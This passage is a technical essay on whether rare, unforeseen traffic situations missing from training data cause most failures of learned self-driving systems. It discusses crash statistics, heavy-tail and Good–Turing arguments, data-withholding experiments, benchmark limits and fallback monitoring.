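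Even a severity threshold that seems objective can change which crashes look common. Jang counted 243 crashes from the period, with or without a supervising driver, that involved an injury, an airbag or a tow of any vehicle. The number fell to 119 when tows counted only if they were of the other party's vehicle. Companies recover a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is weaker evidence of a severe crash for a robotaxi than for a private car. With all tows included, crashes while reversing made up about ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. None of these driverless crashes met the stricter definition, because each had qualified only through a tow of the driverless car.

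There is also a good case for counting rule violations. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even if nobody is hurt. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and no child is crossing, the number of crashes stays at zero, but the next such pass could kill someone. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) also lists avoiding negligent driving and avoiding an unfair distribution of risk as requirements separate from acceptable net risk. The formula for H cannot capture unfair distribution, since it adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. However, counting violations biases the result towards familiar situations, because a car can only violate a rule that somebody has written, and that rule will usually name the situation.

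Weighting failures by severity requires deciding how many light injuries equal a death. Werling and colleagues avoid that decision by setting separate limits for all injuries, for severe or fatal ones, and for deaths. One of their illustrations uses made-up figures of 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. A cause responsible for only the ten deaths would account for about 1% of those 900 cases. Unspecified situations could therefore dominate deaths without dominating injuries, or the other way round. The *RAVE Checklist* warns that factors contributing to minor crashes are not necessarily common in severe ones, so minor crashes are a poor guide to which causes dominate severe crashes.

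The claim that unspecified situations cause most failures of learned driving systems is most plausible and most useful when it concerns crashes to which the vehicle contributed, with severe crashes reported separately. Counting every crash the vehicle was in would make the claim false because other people drive into robotaxis, which has little to do with training data.

### Share and rate

A second invented example shows that the share of failures in unspecified situations can rise sharply while the danger falls. A fleet starts with nine ordinary failures and one unspecified failure per ten million miles. After several years of work, its engineers have reduced each rate to 0.5. The unspecified share has risen from 10% to 50%, even though unspecified failures are half as frequent as before and total failures have fallen by 90%, from ten per ten million miles to one.

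The share rose because the rate of unspecified failures fell more slowly than the total. Jang makes the same point about crash types, noting that a type whose rate falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share afterwards. Unspecified failures are likely to gain share in this way, because a common failure soon appears in the logs several times and engineers can work on it, while a rare kind may appear once or never. Dominance by unspecified situations can therefore be a sign of progress, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the system is.

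The share of failures caused by unspecified situations can also fall while the vehicles become more dangerous. If a bad software update raised ordinary failures from 9 to 19 per ten million miles and left those from unspecified situations at 1, the total would double and the unspecified share would drop from 10% to 5%.

A rate also doesn't give the number of people hurt, which depends on how far the fleet drives as well. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States went from about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven grew about 3.3-fold. By those figures, the number of incidents nearly doubled. Some of the added miles presumably replaced human driving, so a full account would subtract the crashes human drivers would have had on those miles.

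Outsiders can often calculate a share but not a rate, because the Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage. At the end of 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, knew of no company but their own that had released both crash and mileage data for its driverless fleet. Jang's study compares only the mix of crashes, so it can cover every company that files reports but cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than people do.

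## The argument from the number of rare situations

Few outsiders can calculate how often driverless cars fail per mile, so engineers who blame unspecified situations for most failures argue mainly from the nature of traffic. Koopman has supplied much of the argument in talks and essays since 2018. It has five premises:

1. Traffic contains a very large number of rare kinds of situation.
2. Each kind is rare, but the chance of meeting one or another of them is not small.
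3. Any dataset that a company could feasibly collect lacks most of these kinds.
4. A learned driving system tends to fail in situations that its data lack.
5. Engineers find and fix failures in common situations first.

If all five are true, the failures that remain after some years of development should come mainly from rare situations that the data lack.

Koopman gives many examples of rare situations. He has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers give way to crossing jet fighters. Many of his other examples are local habits, such as residents putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces, or students running across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before classes start.

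The argument needs a heavy tail, in which the rare kinds of situation together carry much of the total probability. A long list of rare kinds is not enough. If there were a million kinds and a car met each of them once in 10¹⁸ miles, it would meet one of them only once in a trillion miles, which is too rare to worry about. Koopman introduces the idea with the Powerball lottery. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets will almost certainly not contain a winner, and an estimate of the payouts based on that sample would omit the largest. The example explains how a large sample can miss an outcome that matters, but not why many rare outcomes should add up to a large risk. He relies on a calculation from 2018 for that.

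### Koopman's billion test miles

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) first estimates how far a developer would have to drive to validate a vehicle by road testing alone. If the target is one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. He settles on a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

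He then assumes that the vehicle encounters an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, so the test fleet encounters about 1,000 of them. The benefit of fixing them depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

Suppose first that there are 100 kinds and that each occurs once per 100 million miles:

100 × 1/100,000,000 = one surprise per million miles.

Each kind of rare situation turns up about ten times in a billion miles. If the encounters are random and independent, the chance of never encountering a particular kind over that distance is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Koopman writes that, with luck, the engineers fix every bug.

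Now suppose that there are 100,000 kinds and that each occurs once per 100 billion miles:

100,000 × 1/100,000,000,000 = one surprise per million miles.

The fleet again meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all of them are of different kinds, so the engineers have seen only about 1% of the 100,000. If they fix everything they have seen, about 99,000 kinds remain:

99,000 × 1/100,000,000,000 = 0.99 surprises per million miles.

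The average distance between surprises has risen from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, and further testing would increase it very slowly. To halve the rate of surprises, the engineers would need to see half of the kinds of rare situation, which would take about 69 billion miles.

The two fleets were equally safe at the start and met the same number of surprises, but a billion miles of testing fixed nearly all of one fleet's problems and almost none of the other's. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by test driving and fixing the failures that occur.

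Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the same reasoning to a less expensive plan. A developer records 100 million miles of driving, uses the recordings to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. They point out that the recordings will miss a substantial fraction of the events that happen once per 100 million miles. If these events are random, the recordings will miss 37% of them and the road tests will miss 90%. The simulation does little to fill the gap because it is built from the same recordings. In his talk, Koopman makes the related complaint that simulation and test tracks only test things the engineers have thought of.

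The calculation is sound, and it gives good reason to expect that feasible datasets will be incomplete if the tail is heavy. But because it counts only unsafe surprises, it assumes that the missing situations are dangerous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if developers have never seen it.

The calculation also leaves out ordinary errors, so it cannot show by itself that unspecified situations cause most failures. One surprise per million miles is a small share of failures if the fleet also makes ten ordinary errors over that distance, but a large share if it makes only one ordinary error per ten million miles.

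The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far engineers reduce failures in common situations. They will probably start there, because recurring failures are easy to notice and reproduce, but they may not eliminate them. A detector that misses one in 100,000 clearly visible pedestrians could stay near that rate for years, and we can't tell whether it will from the number of rare situations, however large.

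### Estimating what nobody has seen

An engineer at either of Koopman's fleets could find out which world the cars were driving in by checking the log for repeated kinds of surprise. If there were 100 kinds, almost every surprise would be of the same kind as several others, whereas if there were 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this observation into a number. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) recounts, it goes back to Good and Turing, and Good published it in 1953. If n is the number of observations and Φ₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

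probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ Φ₁ / n.

Statisticians call the probability on the left the missing mass. The estimate works because an observation taken out of the log is of a kind absent from the rest only if that kind was seen once. Φ₁/n is therefore the fraction of observations that would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that the method needs no assumption about how common the various kinds are, which is a considerable advantage for traffic, where nobody knows how common they are.

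Suppose a fleet has logged 200 surprises, and 30 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. If the fleet meets one surprise per million miles, a new kind should appear about every 6.7 million miles. For Koopman's fleets, the same formula gives almost zero with 100 kinds and 99% with 100,000, both of which are right.

On the broad reading, a situation is also unspecified if the data contain too few examples of it. The argument can be extended to this reading by estimating the combined probability of the kinds seen exactly once, which is about 2Φ₂/n, where Φ₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If the fleet's log contains 20 kinds seen twice, this probability is 40/200, or 20%. About 35% of future surprises would then come from kinds that the engineers had seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops a similar measure, based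 on a minimum number of examples for each situation, and remarks that researchers have seldom explicitly linked such estimates to the risks of deploying machine learning.

Under ISO 21448, developers should show that a quantity close to the missing mass is small, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* points out that the standard gives neither the number of hazardous scenarios nor their probability.

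A test team that recalculates the estimate every day and stops as soon as it falls below a threshold will sometimes stop too early because of a lucky week. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit on the missing mass that stays valid no matter when the testers stop. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, not on cars.

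Forecasting far beyond the existing data is also risky. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds of situation will appear in further observations. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it performs well until the new observations outnumber the old ones, after which it can become unstable. A company with 100 million miles of logs could use it for the next 100 million miles but should not rely on it for the next billion.

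Finally, the basic estimate treats observations as independent. Koopman warned in a 2026 essay that a power cut could put many robotaxis into difficulty at once. If one power cut added 300 sightings of one kind to the log of 200 surprises, the estimate would drop from 15% to 6%, although the log would contain only one new kind.

Published counts from driving are scarce, but a study by engineers at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern gives an idea of what one would involve. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) investigated why a neural network that processed laser-scanner data sometimes missed vehicles. Most of their recordings came from European motorways. They began with a statistical model of the causes that experts had suggested, such as one vehicle hiding another, reflections and weather.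 They then picked out the scenes to which the model assigned a low probability and asked two experts to look for causes it had left out.

The experts found something new in 33 scenes. They listed ten conditions, which occurred 90 times in all because some scenes contained several. Only one condition, a divider on the road, occurred once. The Good–Turing estimate from these counts is 1/90, or about 1%, which suggests the list was nearly complete.

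The experts could not identify a new condition in another 29 scenes, though. Adee and colleagues treat these as acceptable random occurrences but concede that an unidentified condition may be present. If each of the 29 had a separate cause, there would be 30 conditions seen once among 119 occurrences, and the estimate would rise to 25%. The scenes were a selected sample, so neither estimate describes motorway driving in general. The two estimates differ only in how the unexplained scenes are classified, and crash investigators would have to make the same choice about crashes they could not explain.

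### The curse of rarity

Rare events can cause difficulty during training even after a company has recorded them, as Liu and Feng (2022) describe in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

To train a network, engineers repeatedly adjust its parameters in the direction that seems to improve its performance most. They estimate that direction by averaging over a batch of n examples:

μ ≈ (1/n) × Σ Xᵢ

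Here Xᵢ is the adjustment that example i calls for. Liu and Feng consider a case in which only a small proportion ρ of the examples are critical to safety. The remaining examples contribute nothing to the average in the long run, but each of them adds some random noise. Let σ₁² be the variance per example when engineers average over everything, and σ₂² the variance when they set the contribution of every uncritical example to zero. If the adjustments are typically as large for uncritical examples as for critical ones, then

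σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ.

When one example in a million is critical, the noise from the others makes the variance at least a million times larger, so the engineers would need at least a million times as many examples to find the right direction with the same precision. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. They note that the assumption about the size of the adjustments fits best at the start of training. A network that already handles ordinary scenes well should get smaller adjustments from them, so the effect is presumably weaker later in training.

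The better-known curse of dimensionality is a different problem, in which the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten values for each variable has a thousand points with three variables and ten billion with ten. Deep learning has worked well despite this in the game of Go, which has about 10³⁶⁰ states by Liu and Feng's figure. But a program that plays Go learns something from every game, since each one ends in a win or a loss, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would go about 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

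The obvious remedy is to train mainly on the critical examples. According to Liu and Feng, these must include near misses, because the network has to learn which actions avoid a crash as well as which fail to. Deciding which moments are critical is hard, because even a recording of a crash may begin with an uneventful stretch that is useless for training.

Liu and Feng present the two curses together as the root cause of what the industry calls its "long-tail challenge". But the rare events in their mathematics are crashes and near misses, which can happen in very common situations, so the mathematics supports the claim about unspecified situations less than that phrase suggests. If a robotaxi brakes late behind a stopped car at a traffic light, the event is rare but the situation is common. The curse of rarity would make that mistake hard to train away too, which is a reason to expect ordinary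 errors to persist. It is therefore less certain that engineers will finish with the common situations before rare ones come to cause most failures. Koopman's lottery has the same limitation, since he compares the grand prize to a severe crash and not to an unusual scene.

### How many kinds, and how many fixes

The number of rare kinds depends on how finely engineers divide situations, as well as on traffic itself. If they describe each of 200 surprises in full detail, all 200 will be unique and the Good–Turing estimate will be 100%, but if they file all 200 under "unexpected obstacle", it will be zero. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that a "case" can be anything from a driving situation to a change in a small patch of an image.

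Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured the effect on drone recordings of German motorways. They had a neural network sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then calculated how many scenes a dataset must contain to be 95% certain of including every known category, plus one imaginary new category of a given frequency.

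| Number of categories | Scenes needed if the new category is 1 in 1,000 | Scenes needed if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The training set contained 9,841 scenes. By the less demanding criterion, this was more than twice as many as needed with 64 categories, but about a third as many as needed with 128. For the rarer new category, the number of known categories made almost no difference, because nearly all the effort went into finding the new one. These figures are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues could run only a small part of the simulations their method required. They also had no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

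Experts can define the categories instead. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) ask how a developer can tell when it has collected enough field data. According to Roßberg and colleagues, De Gelder's group estimates how well a dataset covers the operational design domain from tags that people assign to scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues object that this method misses any scenario that no tag covers.

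For safety, it may be most useful to group situations by the fix they require. Li and colleagues let testers count a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have handled it, so two failures that look different are of the same kind if one fix handles both. For example, people in yellow rain jackets and people in yellow construction vests appear in different places and weather, but a perception system that mistakes yellow things for road signs may need only one fix to detect both.

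This greatly affects Koopman's second example. The table below keeps his 100,000 kinds and billion test miles but lets each fix cover a group of several kinds, on the assumption that engineers need to see only one kind in a group to fix them all.

| Kinds covered by one fix | Fixes needed | Share found in a billion miles | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |
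| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | almost 100% | over 20 billion |

Koopman's pessimism about testing is still justified if a typical fix covers ten kinds of rare situation, but if it covers a thousand, his second example becomes equivalent to his first, and testing works.

The Bosch study offers some evidence that causes are shared. Of the 90 occurrences that the experts recorded, 40 involved two ordinary conditions, dense traffic and the dimensions of vehicles. When Adee and colleagues added traffic density to their model, the number of scenes that were improbable under the model fell by about a quarter. But this was a single study of one type of sensor, and the team was explaining missed detections rather than fixing them. Defenders of the argument can also reply that a shared cause helps only if engineers can remove it, and Koopman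 doubts that they always can.

The weight of the tail is also an open question, and the people who made the argument have mostly said so. Koopman wrote "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)" on the slide that shows the distribution. He and Wagner discuss what follows "if" the tail is heavy, and in his 2026 essay he says only that it "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. Gansch and Adee are more definite in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), where they call "unknown unknowns" the main contributor to the problem of validating automated driving in the long tail. They cite Koopman's 2018 paper and a magazine article about self-driving cars and kangaroos, neither of which establishes how much probability the tail carries.

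Theory cannot settle this argument. Li and colleagues observe that nobody can put a useful upper limit on the missing mass, the total probability of situations not yet observed, before collecting data, because a distribution with a heavy enough tail would keep it close to 100%. But this gives no reason to assume that the actual tail is that heavy. A company with good logs could plot the number of distinct failures against miles driven and see whether the curve was flattening. To check the result, outsiders would need to see both the curve and the rules for deciding which failures were distinct.

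### Changing roads and new cities

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to anyone who expects the curve to flatten permanently, which is that roads change. Li and colleagues prove that the missing mass (the probability of meeting a situation not yet observed) can only fall as testers observe more, but their proof assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. Adee and colleagues note that new phenomena may emerge even if the original list of triggering conditions was sufficient.

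Suppose, for example, that engineers have fixed all 100 kinds in Koopman's first example, and that changes on the road then add five new kinds a year, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. The fleet drives 100 million miles a year, and engineers fix each kind when they first see it. A new kind goes unseen for a year on average, so about five are outstanding at any time, and the fleet encounters one of them about once per 20 million miles. That rate never reaches zero, but it is one-twentieth of the rate at the start. Unspecified situations would then cause most failures only if ordinary errors were less frequent than that.

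Expansion to new cities has a similar effect. Koopman attributes the growing concern about edge cases to companies running more vehicles over more miles in more places. More miles on the same streets produce more encounters with rare situations without raising the rate per mile. A new city can raise that rate, because it has customs, road layouts and events that are missing from the earlier data. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where testing and deployment differ in a known way, but a company entering a new city may not know what the difference is.

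The company can record the city before it carries passengers there. Three months of spring recordings would still miss Halloween and the first day of school. Koopman lists both among the local events that affect driving, and both are on the calendar. A robotaxi that mishandled a crowd of children in costume would add to the evidence for the broad reading but not the narrow one, because anyone planning the launch could have named the situation in advance.

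Koopman and Wagner propose continuing the search for rare situations after release. They accept that a developer will deploy with considerable uncertainty, provided that it expects acceptable safety, monitors the fleet closely and corrects the causes of near misses before people are hurt. Gansch and Adee likewise think that observing vehicles in use is a better way to deal with unknown unknowns than trying to design vehicles to tolerate them. In Koopman's second example, even ten billion miles of monitoring would reveal only about 10% of the kinds of situation if each needed its own fix. The approach is much more promising if near misses are common and one repair covers many situations.

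## Whether missing training data causes the failure

The number of rare situations matters for safety only if learned driving systems tend to fail in situations missing from their training data. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026 by leaving examples out of a system's training and measuring how much worse it drove, or by adding missing examples and measuring how much it improved. They mostly used research models in recorded or simulated traffic, so the results are better evidence about networks than about robotaxi fleets.

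### How a network handles a scene it never saw

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data closely enough that the same process could have produced it, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A new image of a pedestrian in the evening is in-distribution for a network trained on footage from thousands of similar evenings. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained a planner on streets, roundabouts and intersections in Parma, then tested it out-of-distribution on held-out highway segments and streets from other parts of the map.

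A network can handle a new scene because it learns in training which patterns in the input go with which outputs, and a new scene with the same patterns will usually get a suitable output. If a sofa lies in the lane and no training recording contains one, the laser scanner still returns points from something solid, and a planner that has learned to drive round crates and fallen branches may drive round the sofa too.

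In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on the movements of other road users, left out the paths of the Waymo car itself, and then tested how well the models predicted that car's path. The models did reasonably well. Ten miles of other road users' movements were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving, although all of the recordings came from Waymo's own vehicles.

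A network fails to generalise when the correct behaviour depends on something it never had to learn, such as whether a worker is holding the stop sign. It also fails when it has learned a pattern that held only in its training set. For example, one early system probably mistook people in yellow for road signs.

### Withholding a city or a hazard

Much of the evidence comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a planner receives one recorded moment of real driving and plans the next four seconds. A simulator scores the plan out of 100, and leaving the road or causing a collision can bring the score to zero. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They redrew the split so that the training and test sets shared no streets. They then compared models trained on the old split with models trained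 on the new one, testing both groups on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on.

Three planners that use cameras or laser scanners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained on the test streets. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a street, scored 1.5 points lower. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at places where the old training-test split included a training drive and only 0.7 elsewhere. When Poh and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh data from training, DiffusionDrive and another planner lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The baseline also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so remembered streets don't explain the whole drop.

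*Driving on Memory* (2026) reports the opposite result for a planner called DrivoR. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, DrivoR's score there rose from 39.0 to 42.7 on a harder version of NAVSIM that includes artificially rendered views from beside the recorded path. On a different benchmark, leaving two simulated towns out of training barely changed its score in those towns. Poh and colleagues found that DrivoR lost 3.4 points on recorded scenes under their new split, but they leave open whether the loss would persist with rendered views. A missing city seems to lower some planners' scores a good deal and others' only a little, depending on the test.

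A missing city is also a small gap in the training data, since Pittsburgh has the same kinds of road users and traffic lights as Boston. Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, differs more from Boston. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three Singapore districts.

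Missing training data can affect some planners much more than others. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners on Munich traffic with complex pedestrian interactions that one widely used training set lacks. Diffusion Planner, which had learned by imitating the driving in that set, scored 21.5. CaRL, which had learned by trial and error in simulation, scored highest at 72.6, and a purely rule-based planner came second with about 48. One proposed explanation for CaRL's lead is that trial and error puts a planner in awkward positions from which it has to recover, which recordings of competent drivers seldom show.

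In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) withheld a type of hazard from the training data instead of a place. They inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recordings of real traffic so that each emerged from a hidden position at a chosen time. They trained a planner called LatentDriver on demonstrations of safe responses, then repeated the training without one type of hazard and tested the planner on that type.

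| Hazard left out of the demonstrations | Tests | Increase in collisions from leaving it out | Reduction that remained, against training on ordinary recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 216 | 4.0 points | 52.2 points |
| Cyclists | 213 | 1.4 points | 54.3 points |
| Vehicles | 55 | 21.2 points | 24.2 points |

The planner learned to avoid hidden pedestrians almost as well from demonstrations with only cyclists and vehicles as from demonstrations that also included pedestrians. This is modest evidence that one fix can cover several kinds of situation, which would make the long list of rare situations much less daunting. The planner was worse at avoiding hidden vehicles when the demonstrations left them out, perhaps because vehicles arrive faster and take up more of the road. Ma and colleagues caution that leaving out demonstrations also shortened the training, and that the vehicle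 result comes from only 55 tests.

### Adding the missing examples

The full set of demonstrations cut LatentDriver's collisions from 78.4% to 23.7% on 484 tests in which a safe response was still possible once the hazard came into view. The planner also drove more slowly, covering 58 metres instead of 71 in eight seconds when there was no hazard. When Ma and colleagues slowed the planner trained without demonstrations to match, it achieved 57% of the same reduction, so more than half of the benefit did not require learning anything about hidden hazards.

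Road works are a named situation, but most datasets contain few examples of them. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners in simulated work zones built from dashcam videos. One learned planner recovered most of its shortfall after training on work zones from just ten cities, but this only brought it level with another planner that had no such training. The planner with the best score combines learning with a rule-based safety mechanism and also had no work-zone training. Missing examples can be simulated. *SimScale* (2025) reports that simulated scenes raised two planners' scores on a hard NAVSIM test from 24.4 to 30.2 and from 27.5 to 32.6.

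Waymo's dataset of rare scenes shows a much smaller effect. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched driving logs for events such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and routes changed by construction. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers reduced that to 0.03%. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Most fall into categories that the engineers had named before they searched, so the dataset is far more relevant to the broad reading of "unspecified" than to the narrow one.

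People rated possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's plan scores well if it is close to a highly rated path. A baseline model scored 7.14 on a similar internal test, and fine-tuning on the rare segments raised this to 7.22. Adding cameras raised the score by another 0.08, and sampling several plans added 0.09. Fine-tuning on rare segments therefore helped no more than adding cameras. But the training portion is about 11 hours of driving, and the comparison has no error margins, so it is weak evidence that more rare examples would not help.

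The scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours. They let their models drive in simulated 30-second scenarios and counted a failure when the model caused a collision, or went much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures η fell with the computing power C used in training, roughly as

η = a × C^(−b) + K

where a and b are positive constants and K is a floor that more computing would not lower. If b were 0.2, an invented value, halving the part above the floor would take 32 times the computing power. A similar floor appeared in the models' prediction error, and Baniodeh and colleagues are unsure whether it comes from real unpredictability in traffic, the limits of the dataset or information lost between perception and planning. If traffic itself is the cause, more data would not lower the floor. The model and the dataset grew together with the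 computing power, so the study cannot say how much of the improvement came from data alone.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the size of the dataset from 16 to 8,192 hours and tested on separate geographical areas. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of their data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Once the dataset was large, the bigger of two networks improved faster in all three manoeuvres as data was added, which suggests that a network's size can limit what it learns from rare examples. More data does not always help. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports better collision results from training on selected key frames than on the whole clips that contained them, and Waymo's attempt to train its cars to stop for school buses failed.

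### Models that have read the internet

Several recent driving models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. This makes it harder to say which situations are missing from the training data. A company's driving recordings may contain no kangaroos, but the images used to train the vision-language model may contain many. The driving model could then recognise a kangaroo even though it was never trained on an example of braking for one.

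Three entries built on the same family of vision-language models scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99 on Waymo's rare scenes. Two diffusion planners, which generate a path by refining random noise, scored 7.72 and 7.78, and a small network without a language model scored 7.54. Xu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps the language-based models draw on several datasets. This is plausible, but the entries also differed in data, prompts and reinforcement learning. The top entry was trained directly on the raters' score as its reward, so its lead may have little to do with general knowledge.

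A driving system must also act on the hazards it recognizes. A model can describe a hazard correctly and still plan a path that doesn't account for it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces another dataset of rare scenes, describes this problem in its title.

### What open-loop scores say about crashes

Many of these results come from open-loop tests, in which the planner never carries out its plan. The usual measure is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one:

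ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖

Here yₜ is the planned position at step t, ŷₜ is the recorded position and T is the number of steps. If the recorded driver waited behind a bus, a plan to pass it safely gets a large error, while a plan that drifts half a metre towards a cyclist gets a small one. Xu and colleagues found that some entries with among the lowest path errors scored poorly under the raters' scheme, and that some with high path errors scored well.

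The raters' scheme is an improvement, but it does not count crashes either, so an average of 7.99 does not show how many there would be. At higher speeds, a plan gets full marks if, after three seconds, it is within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise of a well-rated path, even though one metre can be the difference between a near miss and a collision. Any plan far from all the rated paths gets 4 points, whether it is a harmless alternative or would hit someone.

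NAVSIM checks for collisions, but only over four seconds that begin from a human driver's position and speed. *Driving on Memory* replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives through the same place, so the planner could not see current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. If the human driver had already begun to brake, the car's initial speed and acceleration revealed it. In a closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what the planner receives next, the planner without cameras scored 34.7, against 61.0 with them, and completed only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction.

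*LaWanle* (2026) found a similar mismatch at junctions. Driving straight on at the start of a turn rarely takes the car off the road within four seconds, so NAVSIM scores it almost as highly as turning. Some models with small NAVSIM penalties on turns were among those that most often drove straight through junctions in closed-loop tests.

Baniodeh and colleagues provide the best evidence for open-loop scores. As one family of models grew, its failures in simulation fell along with its prediction error. Such scores can probably rank versions of the same design, but they don't measure how often a system crashes, so an 11-point drop in a city missing from the training data does not mean 11% more crashes there.

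### When the vehicle notices that it is unsure

A vehicle that would mishandle an unfamiliar scene can still avoid a crash if it detects the problem and switches to a simpler behaviour. Engineers can measure how far an input lies from the training examples, as Schmidt and colleagues do, or compare the outputs of several separately trained networks. They can also train a monitor to predict the planner's mistakes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies such monitors to four planners whose plans came within a metre of another road user about one time in thirteen. These monitors also learn from recordings, so they may not warn about situations missing from those recordings.

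Once warned, the vehicle can slow down, stop or ask for remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer its questions or suggest a path. Let u be the chance that the system would mishandle the scene unaided, d the chance that it notices in time, and r the chance that the fallback goes wrong. If u is the same whether or not the system notices, the probability of failure per encounter is

p = u × [(1 − d) + d × r].

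If u is 50% and r is 2%, both invented values, a system that notices nine times in ten fails in about 6% of encounters, and one that notices half the time fails in about 26%. The value of u is generous, because a network may be most confident in the scenes it has misread.

Slowing down helps even when the car can't identify the hazard. Ma and colleagues ran 61 tests with hidden pedestrians in which they found no safe response once the pedestrian was visible. A simple rule-based driver hit the pedestrian every time. A more cautious version did so in 11.6% of tests, but it covered 24 metres instead of 41 in four seconds on a clear road. Slower collisions also do less harm. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a planner trained in one simulated town completed only 5.8% of its routes in four others, but its average collision speed there was 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for two rivals.

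Extra time does little to help an overconfident system. LatentDriver crashed more often when Ma and colleagues gave it three seconds between a cyclist's appearance and the potential collision instead of one. In 29 situations it avoided the cyclist when it had one second but hit them when it had three, usually without braking. With one second, it had apparently avoided the collision by passing before the cyclist arrived. Detecting a hazard is not always enough either, as with the Waymo car that detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and drove on.

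Sometimes there is too little time for any response, but a short delay usually still leaves a safe one available. Of the tests where a safe response existed, 85% still had one after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and 78% after half a second. That may be enough time for software, but a remote worker could not read and answer a question that quickly. A car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres a second, so remote assistance is useful mainly when the car has already stopped or can safely wait.

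Stopping has its own risks. Ma and colleagues also replayed 148 natural encounters. In 109 of them, the other road user was following behind. The planner trained on their demonstrations came into contact with the other road user 20 percentage points more often than the one trained on ordinary recordings. The replay exaggerates the difference because a recorded driver cannot brake for a car that hesitates, but real drivers sometimes fail to brake too.

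The remote worker can also be wrong. If a car correctly hesitates at a flooded underpass and the worker misjudges the water as shallow from the video, the car may drive in on that advice. The unfamiliar scene started this failure, but more training data for the driving network might not have prevented it. A power cut could also produce more requests than the staff can handle promptly. If 100 cars request help at once and ten workers need two minutes for each, the last cars wait 20 minutes, possibly while blocking a lane.

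### How far absence predicts failure

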